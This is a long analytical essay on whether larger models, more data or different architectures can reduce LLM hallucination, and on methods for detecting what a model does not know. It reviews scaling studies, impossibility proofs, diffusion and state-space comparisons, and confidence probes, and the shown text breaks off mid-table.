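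*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the world keeps producing new facts after a training corpus is collected. Even a corpus of everything ever written would not include next week's election results.

A model also can't always recall a fact that was in its training data. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models of up to 32 billion parameters about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, repeating each question 150 times. On many questions, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. Ricco and colleagues attribute these errors to unstable recall, because the model evidently had the knowledge.

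Smith and colleagues studied recall in a larger range of models. They asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and a program checked the titles, authors, years and other details against catalogues. Their main analysis covered 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality, and 74% to 94% within a single model family.

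In three of the four model families, multiplying the parameters by ten raised the quality score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.22 to 0.24. A topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher. The number of publications may matter less partly because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones, as Smith and colleagues assume in their theory.

They explain the effect of size through interference. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the representations overlap and recalling one fact picks up noise from others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network reduces the noise. This could explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. The results fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. The instructions also required ten references without commentary,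 which discouraged models from abstaining.

### The supply of text

If LeCun is right that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet, developers cannot halve the data term again by collecting more public text. Starting from 20 trillion tokens, they would need about 130 trillion under the re-estimated formula, or about 230 trillion with DeepMind's unrounded exponent. LeCun has a commercial interest in a low figure, and his estimate excludes private documents and messages, some of which developers might be able to license.

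Synthetic data, which is text that models write for training, could increase the number of tokens, but whether it reduces hallucination depends on what information it adds. A model cannot supply a birthday it has never seen, and a wrong guess adds a falsehood to the corpus. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) cites research that attributes the breakdown of models trained on their own output to the loss of the rare parts of the distribution. Hallucinations about arbitrary facts are also most common in those parts.

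Synthetic text is more promising for programming and mathematics, because a computer can check many of the results before training. Developers could also have a model restate a rare fact in many ways, which should make the fact easier to memorise. This would lower the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once, but it would not supply any missing birthdays. The rate would no longer be a good estimate of how much is missing, because the copies are not independent samples.

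### Comparisons of models by size

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether larger models are better at recognising impossible programming requests. They wrote 270 such requests across six programming languages. Some asked for something that violates a theorem, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked the model to use a plausible software package or feature that does not exist. They also included 91 similar but possible requests to catch models that refuse too readily.

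They gave these requests to 17 models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They refused only one of 1,547 possible requests.

| Parameters | Models | Hallucination on theoretical impossibilities | On plausible but nonexistent software | On nonexistent npm and Rust packages |
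|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it and covers JavaScript packages from the npm registry and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, invented details for every one. For one package, it gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. An attacker could register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

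The difference between the columns fits the distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts. A model can learn why exact counting needs more than a fixed amount of memory and apply that reasoning to a new request. But no rule shows that a well-formed package name is unregistered. A model would have to know almost the entire registry, or recognise that it doesn't know the package and decline to answer.

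Dasu and colleagues regard OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as their cleanest comparison because the models share a family and a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests, although one has 117 billion parameters and the other 21 billion. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). However, the models differ only modestly in how many parameters they use for each token, with 5.1 billion in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller.

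The study has other limits. The twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt their results. The smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the largest from 2025 and 2026, so the table mixes the effect of size with that of newer training methods. The study ran each request once per model and included no closed models such as GPT-5. Results varied widely within the large group too. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, hallucinated on only 31% of the requests for nonexistent software. On 28 of the full set of 361 requests, it ran out of space while reasoning and gave no answer.

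*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including closed ones, on general knowledge. Its program picks random people, companies, paintings and other subjects from the database Wikidata and asks the model for a short overview that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first compares the answer with a description of the subject to see whether it is about the right subject. If the answer passes, a second check looks for the three facts. Each model answered 150 questions in each of ten rounds.

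Errors about the subject itself fell by more than three quarters, from 54.75% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in the larger closed models. Errors of detail fell by about half, from roughly 51.5% to 27%. Among the more capable models, about 40% of responses still had exactly one faulty detail. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models are good at identifying what to discuss but still have difficulty retaining precise details.

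The companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a better comparison. Errors about the subject fell from 44% in the version with 8 billion parameters to 11% in the one with 405 billion, and errors of detail fell from 52% to 27%. But models of almost the same size can still differ by a factor of two. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a subject error rate of 27%, while Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, had a rate of 55%.

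The detail rate also overstates hallucination, because the program counts as errors any facts the answer omits. The two checks matched human judgments 79% and 88% of the time.

The results of two further studies are compatible with these, although they seem to show that size does not help. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models are less reliable because errors build up faster over a long answer. On one of the tests, however, the larger Qwen3 models gave more accurate answers overall. Between the smallest and largest models, the error rate at the start of an answer fell from 63% to 11%, and the share of supported claims, averaged over the whole answer, rose from 37% to 75%.

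*AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger models know more facts but do not consistently hallucinate less. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Suppose scaling raises the share of right answers from 20% to 50%, and both before and after, the model answers 80% of the remaining questions wrongly and abstains on the rest. Wrong answers fall from 64% to 40% of all questions, but the hallucination rate stays at 80%.

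### Whether small exponents form a wall

Coveney and Succi, who work on computer simulation, argue that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science with any realistic amount of resources. They take their exponents from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, which estimated 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. They round these up generously to 0.1 and treat the loss as an error. Cutting the error to a tenth would then take 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With the estimated exponent of 0.05 for computation, it would take 10^20 times as much computation.

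They claim that the returns from adding resources are too small to sustain, not that progress has stopped. By their strict definition, a wall would mean that more resources made the results worse, and they accept that this had not happened.

The main objection is that the 2020 formula has no constant term E. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that omitting E can make exponents appear less than half their actual size. When they included it, small two-layer transformers trained on language had a data exponent of about 0.5. A theory in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also predicts 0.5. The table shows how much including E matters.

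| Exponent | What it describes | Resources needed to halve it | Resources needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The whole loss, in Coveney and Succi | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.28 | The data term, in Hoffmann and colleagues | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| 0.37 | The data term, in Besiroglu and colleagues | 6.5 times | 500 times |
| 0.5 | Loss above the constant, in Barkeshli and colleagues | 4 times | 100 times |

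Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that the constant does not change their conclusion. As a model grows, the constant makes up a growing share of the loss, so the total loss falls ever more slowly and its effective exponent drops from about 1/3 to between 0.05 and 0.1. They add that the error of a sound numerical method should approach zero as resources increase.

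Their arithmetic is right, but the argument still fails. The constant E represents the unpredictability of text, so a model whose loss equals E has no prediction error left. In the re-estimated formula, E is 1.82, so no amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. This limit does not measure how often the model makes false statements. Coveney and Succi themselves warned in 2025 that loss is not a true measure of error.

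Their broader point about computation still holds, but less strongly. Halving both the parameter term and the data term in the re-estimated formula takes about 49 times as much computation, and cutting both to a tenth takes about 400,000 times as much. These increases are large, though far smaller than a factor of 10^20.

Counting actual errors is a more direct test. The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models has about fifty times as many parameters as the smaller. An exponent of 0.1 would predict an error rate about a third lower. Robertson and colleagues found that errors about the subject fell by 75% and errors of detail by 48%. Two models are too few to establish a scaling law for hallucination, but these results show that false statements can fall much faster than the loss exponents suggest.

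Progress since 2025 is also evidence against a general limit on AI progress, though weaker evidence against a limit on pretraining alone. Coveney and Succi cited GPT-4.5, a very large model that improved at writing but gained little in mathematics and science. They excluded reasoning models, which OpenAI and others were already improving through reinforcement learning. Models became much more capable even though pretraining loss fell slowly, as in the coding progress that Amodei describes.

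*Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that a wall is specific to a task, a training set-up and a range of budgets. When errors stop falling, the model may have reached a real floor, be temporarily short of data or have yet to acquire an ability, and these cases can look alike over a short range of budgets. Training for longer or changing the design, then testing on the same data, can help tell them apart. MiniMax-M3's much lower error rate on nonexistent software packages suggests that the other large models had not reached a floor on that task.

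## Whether the architecture makes hallucination unavoidable

Sceptics argue that hallucination comes from the design of language models, which would mean that neither more data nor more parameters would remove it. They cite mathematical proofs, an argument about generating text one token at a time, and claims about what transformers can compute and represent. A useful test of each argument is whether it would apply equally to the designs that might replace language models.

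### Proofs that cover every program

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof. It treats a language model as a computer program that produces an output for every input, and the truth as a function f that gives exactly one right answer to every possible question. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if it still answers at least one question differently from f no matter how much it is trained.

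The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It puts the models in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. A model changes as it trains, so each stage of its training gets its own place in the list of models. The proof then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. For example, if model 1 answers question 1 with 4, model 2 answers question 2 with 7, and model 3 answers question 3 with 2, the correct answers could be 5, 8 and 3. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

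A small change makes the number of errors infinite. If the right answer to question 10 differs from the answers of all the first ten models, the right answer to question 11 from those of the first eleven, and so on, then model 10 is wrong on question 10 and every later question. This works for any list a program could generate. One such list contains every existing language model, because they all run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

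The proof does not depend on transformers, tokens or training text. It applies equally to a search engine, a pocket calculator or a system built on LeCun's principles. It also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. It therefore gives no reason to prefer another architecture.

The truth in the proof is also artificial, because Xu and colleagues define it to contradict the models. A calculator "hallucinates" relative to some function defined this way, but it still adds reliably. Xu and colleagues write that a model that answers some unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world". They then conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, but they do not show that the questions people ask belong to such a world.

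The proof also does not rule out abstention, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model can refuse any number of questions. A model can be incomplete without making false statements, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* presents refusal as a dilemma because refusing shows that the model is incomplete.

The diagonal proof gives no error rate, unlike the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for base models. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) explain why infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users see a failure only about once in every million questions they ask.

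Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any set of correct answers and any fixed distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers it has seen and returns an empty reply to everything else. Because this program cannot generalise, it has to see almost every question short enough to be common. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, so nobody could build a useful chatbot this way. But the result shows that the diagonal proof sets no minimum error rate.

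In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025, in the AAAI 2026 proceedings), Shi, Wang and colleagues extend the diagonal proof to models that assign probabilities to their answers. For each model, they pick a question and declare the model's most probable answer wrong. This guarantees very little, because with a million possible outputs, the most probable one might have a probability only slightly above one in a million.

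Their second limit comes from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a language model gave the right answer with a probability above 50% on all but a finite number of programs, someone could combine it with a table of the exceptions to get the program that Turing ruled out. Every model must therefore fail on infinitely many cases, as must every other computer, but a model can reply that it doesn't know.

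The third limit is storage. A finite model cannot reproduce a random string too long for it to store. Shi and colleagues compare this to asking a model to recite a particular paragraph of the novel *1984*. Of the three limits, this is the closest to everyday hallucination, and it resembles the interference between stored facts that Smith and colleagues described. However, a model that cannot recall a passage can still decline to recite it.

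Shi and colleagues also prove that a model can escape these limits by consulting an oracle, an outside source that always returns the truth, and they treat document retrieval as an example. But they define truth as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that repeats the oracle's answer is right by definition. A real search system is another computer program, so the diagonal proof also applies to the model and search system together. In their experiment with the model Mistral-7B and a collection of invented scientific facts, retrieval reached about 98.6% accuracy.

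### Errors that build up as a model writes

LeCun's best-known argument is that errors accumulate when a model generates an answer token by token. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and that the answer never recovers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 0.004% of the time. To get 90% of 1,000-token answers right, a model would need an e of about one in 10,000.

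The calculation doesn't require full independence, only that e, the chance that a token is wrong when everything before it is right, stays the same throughout the answer. But that chance varies from token to token. In the sentence "Kalai wrote his dissertation in 2001", the year is much more likely to be wrong than the word "in". An answer with two risky facts, each with a 5% chance of error, is right about 90% of the time whether it uses 30 tokens or 300.

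A weaker version of the argument still holds, because longer answers usually contain more facts and so more chances for error. If each fact independently had a 95% chance of being correct, a biography with 20 facts would be entirely correct only 36% of the time. A human biographer with the same error rate per fact would do no better, so this version doesn't depend on autoregressive generation.

The assumption that an answer never recovers from a wrong token also fails for reasoning models. If it held, writing more tokens before the final answer could only lower accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly by writing out its working. A wrong token in the working does no harm if the model corrects it before the final answer.

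Models don't reliably correct their mistakes, though. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models 200 factual questions each and kept 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The models didn't correct the mistake in any of these answers. One of the three, Qwen3.6-27B, is a reasoning model and gave 21 of the answers. The sample probably understates how often it corrects itself, because any mistake it fixed in its reasoning before answering would have been left out.

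The researchers then replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Errors fell about as much when the researchers inserted a different wrong fact instead, so the drop doesn't show that the models had stored the right fact and missed it because of a bad first token. When the researchers asked the question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. The first error came from missing knowledge, and the text the model had already written affected how many errors followed.

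*PHRBench* (2026) tests whether models recover from false information they are given. It adds either a true or a false statement to 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with false statements than with true ones. In several families the larger models lost more points, although they also corrected false premises more often. Qwen2.5 lost 4.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 8.0 points at 72 billion, but these were about the same share of each model's accuracy (16% and 15%). In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the larger models also lost a larger share of their accuracy.

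In the July 2026 study whose overall error rates appeared in the previous section, Chakrabarti examined whether errors multiply within a single answer. The study covered 11 models from three families and three sets of prompts, including subjects from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, Claude, searched the web to check each claim in the answers. Chakrabarti then estimated the error rate at the start of an answer and how much it had risen by the end. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of prompts on 401 topics. Its last two columns are approximate values derived from the others.

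| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The paper's claim that larger models are less reliable refers to the relative rise in errors from the start of an answer to the end. This rise generally grows with model size. But the largest model made fewer errors at the end of its answers than the smallest made at the start. In percentage points, the rise was greatest in the model with 4 billion parameters.

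The study's most dramatic figure comes from prompts for biographies, where the relative rise in the error rate from start to end was 39 times as large for the largest Qwen3 model as for a smaller one. But the smaller model already made errors in 90% of its claims at the start, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% before reaching 100%. The largest model still got substantially worse, with its error rate rising from about 14% at the start of a biography to about 45% at the end.

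Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, which contradicts the independence assumption. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Despite the higher ratio, the larger model was less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one, and multiplying by the ratios gives a fall from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported one.

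Such clustering makes the simple formula overestimate how many answers contain errors, for a given average error rate. Suppose answers contain 100 tokens and 1% of all tokens are wrong. If errors are independent, 63% of answers contain at least one. If errors come in groups of ten, only 10% of answers contain any, but each of those has at least ten wrong tokens.

An experiment by Chakrabarti suggests that some of these errors arise from how models choose tokens. Where a model's next-token probabilities differed sharply from a stronger model's, Chakrabarti adjusted the weaker model's probabilities to make the difference less variable while keeping its average the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The method requires a stronger model running alongside. Chakrabarti also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode and did not test reasoning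 chains, where self-correction would matter most.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) offers a different account, in which transformers pass early errors along without amplifying or quickly correcting them. Neither account implies LeCun's exponential decline, which also requires that a model's later output can never repair an error.

### What a transformer can compute before it answers

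A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of processing for each token it generates. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou studied what this prevents transformers from doing. Their main example is function composition, where a model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another.

Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of 1,000 people and each mother's birthplace, then asks where Ana's mother was born. In a single attention layer, the position that produces the answer collects information from the rest of the prompt all at once, so it cannot first identify Ana's mother and then retrieve her birthplace. To guarantee the correct answer, it would have to collect enough information to cover every possible mother.

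A list of birthplaces for 1,000 mothers takes about 10,000 bits if there are 1,000 possible birthplaces. For n people and n possible places, the list takes n log₂ n bits. The number of attention heads, the size of the vectors and the numerical precision determine how much information an attention layer can pass to one position. Once n log₂ n exceeds that amount, the layer must get some questions wrong, however it is trained.

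This is an architectural limit in the strict sense, but it applies to a single layer. A two-layer model can find the mother in the first layer and use her name in the second. For transformers with many layers, Peng and colleagues rely on widely accepted but unproven conjectures about which problems are hard to compute.

Writing out intermediate steps weakens the limit further. The model can write the name of Ana's mother, which becomes part of its input, and then look up her mother's birthplace in another pass through the network. Each new token gives it another pass, so the longer its working, the more steps it can do in sequence. The working also serves as memory. Practical limits remain, because a long calculation takes time, may exceed the space available and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

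A similar distinction applies to arguments from computing time. Papernotes' *Hallucination Stations* summarises a paper's argument that a transformer must hallucinate on any task that needs more computation than one step provides. One step provides about N²·d operations for an input of N tokens and vectors of size d. Xu and colleagues list problems that would take existing models too long, such as writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which is about a million strings for n = 20.

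But a limit on one step does not apply to an answer that takes many steps, and a model that writes a million strings performs at least a million steps. Some problems remain too large for any realistic number of steps. A model might give a false answer to these, but it could also respond that the task is too large or write a program to do it.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) covers a broader range of failures. It separates failures that involve acting in a physical setting from those that don't, and divides the second group into failures of informal, intuitive reasoning and failures of formal logic. According to Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, its examples include failing to combine several mathematical problems or to check a claim that depends on several facts. Models may also change their answer when someone rewords the question. The survey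 attributes such failures to an inability to plan holistically and think in depth.

Peiyang Song, one of its authors, told Live Science that scaling alone is unlikely to resolve every reasoning failure and that human-level reasoning may need new architectures. Song also listed better training among the possible remedies and called language models "clearly part of the AGI picture" (artificial general intelligence, a common term for human-level AI). This position is more cautious than the article's headline. A collection of transformer failures can show what needs fixing, but blaming the architecture would also require evidence that another design succeeds on the same tasks after similar training.

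Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute went further, telling Live Science that step-by-step reasoning is still next-token prediction "dressed up as a chain of thought". That may be a fair description of the mechanism, but a transformer that writes down the mother's name can still answer questions that a single layer cannot.

### Whether models represent only words

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that transformers hallucinate because they learn which tokens tend to occur together and have no representation of the things the tokens refer to. A transformer places "Socrates" near "Athens" because the words appear in the same texts. Where the training text is sparse, the model continues the pattern and generates made-up details. On this view, rewarding abstention changes the model's style but gives it no way to detect that it lacks a fact.

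Their main evidence is an experiment they describe in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The Licensing Oracle is a program that checks a model's claims before the user sees them. It turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, such as a river, "flows through" and a state. It then compares the claim with a database of facts and a set of logical rules. The system gives the answer if the claim passes and abstains if it doesn't.

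The system gave no false answers to questions about American rivers and philosophers, and it was 89.1% accurate. Ordinary document retrieval was 89.5% accurate but came with no guarantee against false answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov also fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma to abstain when it lacked the answer, and its abstentions were correct only 56.7% of the time. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination.

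The experiment cannot support that conclusion. The oracle has the facts that decide whether an answer is right, and the evaluation assumes that it extracts every claim perfectly. Under those conditions it blocks every false claim by design, and would do so even if the model had a detailed representation of American geography and made occasional mistakes. The poor result from fine-tuning comes from one method on one model, so it doesn't rule out other ways of training a model to abstain.

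A transformer must produce tokens, but it can still refrain from answering, because "I don't know" consists of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that a model learns this phrase as just another pattern and has no internal state that corresponds to ignorance. The evidence is against the strong form of this claim. Sadi and colleagues cite several studies in which a network's internal activity often indicated whether an answer was correct even when the text did not. Nakkiran and colleagues' results on the calibration of base models are also evidence against it.

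Other experiments have looked directly for representations of the world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The network had therefore learned something about the game that produced the text and used it to predict moves.

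The Othello experiment refutes the general claim that next-token prediction can produce only associations between tokens. It does not show that a chatbot has an accurate model of politics or medicine, because Othello is a small game with fixed rules.

Neither side of this dispute settles the cause of hallucination. A model could represent geography well and still lack a stranger's birthday. And a database has no understanding of rivers, but it can report that it has no entry for one. (LeCun's world models matter more for human-level intelligence than for this question.)

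### How other designs compare

The most direct test would be to train different designs on the same text and count their false statements. Sadi and colleagues come closest to this in another part of their study, where they compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of state-space models. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, whereas a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. The developers of Pythia and Mamba trained both families on the same corpus and split the text into tokens in the same way.

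The largest model in each family, with 2.8 billion parameters, answered three of 200 difficult factual questions correctly. Both models gave false answers to 182 of the same questions. Replacing attention therefore did not help when the models lacked the facts, as the theory by Kalai and colleagues would predict. But the models answered so few questions correctly that the test could not have revealed a modest difference.

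*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) provides a possible explanation. It compared the same two models and found that information moves through them in similar ways when they recall a fact. The researchers suggest that this similarity comes from the shared task of predicting the next token rather than from the architecture.

The two families did differ when the prompt contained a falsehood. Sadi and colleagues placed false versions of 111 simple facts, such as Sydney being Australia's capital, among unrelated true statements. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood when the text was 31 lines long. It leaves out the smallest pair, which often failed to read the planted line.

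| Approximate parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 95% | 51% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97% | 71% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 96% | 29% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95% | 76% |

The difference remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models in a pair had recalled correctly without the text. Mamba usually gave its own answer instead of the text's, although the 370-million-parameter version often gave neither.

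This does not clearly favour state-space models, because the prompts began with worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. Pythia followed these instructions, and Mamba often did not. If the text had corrected something the models had learned wrongly, Pythia's behaviour would have been better. Mamba's resistance also varied with size without a clear trend, and none of the models had more than 3 billion parameters or any post-training.

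Diffusion language models test LeCun's objection to token-by-token generation more directly. They start with an answer made of blanks and fill it in over many rounds, in any order, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with autoregressive models of similar size. LLaDA has a similar design to Llama 3 but was trained differently. Dream's developers took a copy of Qwen2.5 and trained it further as a diffusion model, so Dream started with the same knowledge as Qwen2.5. The table gives the results on short questions drawn from Wikipedia, with the last column calculated from the first two.

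| Model | Right | Refused | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion (autoregressive) | 10% | 29% | 86% | 61% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion (diffusion) | 4% | 21% | 95% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion (autoregressive) | 9% | 18% | 89% | 73% |
| Dream, 7 billion (diffusion) | 6% | 27% | 93% | 67% |

When they answered, the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA were wrong more often than Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, respectively. Dream gave fewer wrong answers overall than Qwen2.5, but only because it refused more questions. When Guo and Tan asked about things that do not exist, Dream accepted the false premise 98.5% of the time, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5, and LLaDA accepted it 87% of the time, compared with 73% for Llama 3.

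According to Guo and Tan, the problem arises partly because these models cannot change a token once they have filled it in. An early mistake therefore stays in the answer, much as it does in autoregressive generation, and the model fits the remaining text around it. Allowing more rounds improved Dream's long answers but made almost no difference to LLaDA, which mostly filled in its answers from left to right anyway. *TDGNet* (2026), however, reports that false content in diffusion models is sometimes corrected during generation, though it can also persist or appear late.

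Models that describe images provide similar evidence. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Dimple, a diffusion model, hallucinated more than LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model trained on the same data. Dimple can also generate text in an autoregressive style, so the two methods can be compared in the same network. On 500 photographs, 19.6% of the objects Dimple mentioned were not in the picture when it used diffusion, compared with 16.2% when it used the autoregressive style. In two other models, the change was tiny or came with much shorter descriptions.

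These results count against the idea that generating tokens in order is the main cause of hallucination. They are weaker evidence that diffusion is inherently worse, because developers have had much less time to refine it and newer versions can revise tokens. The comparisons also use small models, and most only roughly match the training data.

There is even less evidence about LeCun's preferred alternative, joint-embedding models. These learn to predict an abstract representation of a missing or future part of their input, such as the next moments of a video, instead of its exact pixels or words. Most of them do not produce text, so their output contains no statements to check, and none of the comparisons above includes one. Nobody can say whether such a model would hallucinate less than a transformer until someone trains one on the same data to answer the same questions.

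## Whether models can tell what they do not know

A model can abstain at the right times only if its internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. If it does differ, many hallucinations occur because the model fails to use information it already has, and further training could correct them. If it doesn't, training can only change how often the model answers "I don't know", as Ackermann and Emanuilov argue, and a reliable check would have to come from outside the model.

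### Asking the model

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. On this view, training teaches a model the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how often those people are right.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. A model first proposed an answer to a question. The researchers then gave it the question and answer again, with the options (A) True and (B) False, and took the probability it assigned to (A) as its confidence. Without worked examples, this probability usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average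 answer. Keeping only those answers improved accuracy more for larger models.

A second method predicted, before the model answered, whether it would be right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were right. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

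After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Adding three other kinds of task to the training, none of them word problems, raised the word-problem score to 0.75. The signal therefore carried over imperfectly to new subjects, and the model's confidence levels carried over less well than its ranking of questions.

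Such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of what the predictors learned was specific to the model.

### Comparing several answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a method that doesn't ask for a confidence at all. It puts the same question to a model about ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. In the simplest version, p_i is the share of answers in group i, and the spread is

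semantic entropy = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a painter was born, and it words each answer differently. Entropy calculated from the wording would be the same whether the answers named one city or ten, but semantic entropy would be higher if they named ten.

| Ten answers, all worded differently | Entropy of the wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All mean Lyon | 2.30 | 0 |
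| Seven mean Lyon, two Paris and one Nice | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Each names a different town | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the True/False method and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The classifier did worse on kinds of questions it had not seen in training, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

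The grouping can go wrong. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply. More seriously, the method detects only errors that vary between attempts, like those Ricco and colleagues found by repeating questions 150 times. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero.

### Reading the network's activity

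Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the network as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to score every token of a long answer. To get training data, they had Claude search the web and label the names, dates and citations in other models' answers as supported or not. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The stronger probe also adds a small set of trainable parameters to the model.

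| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
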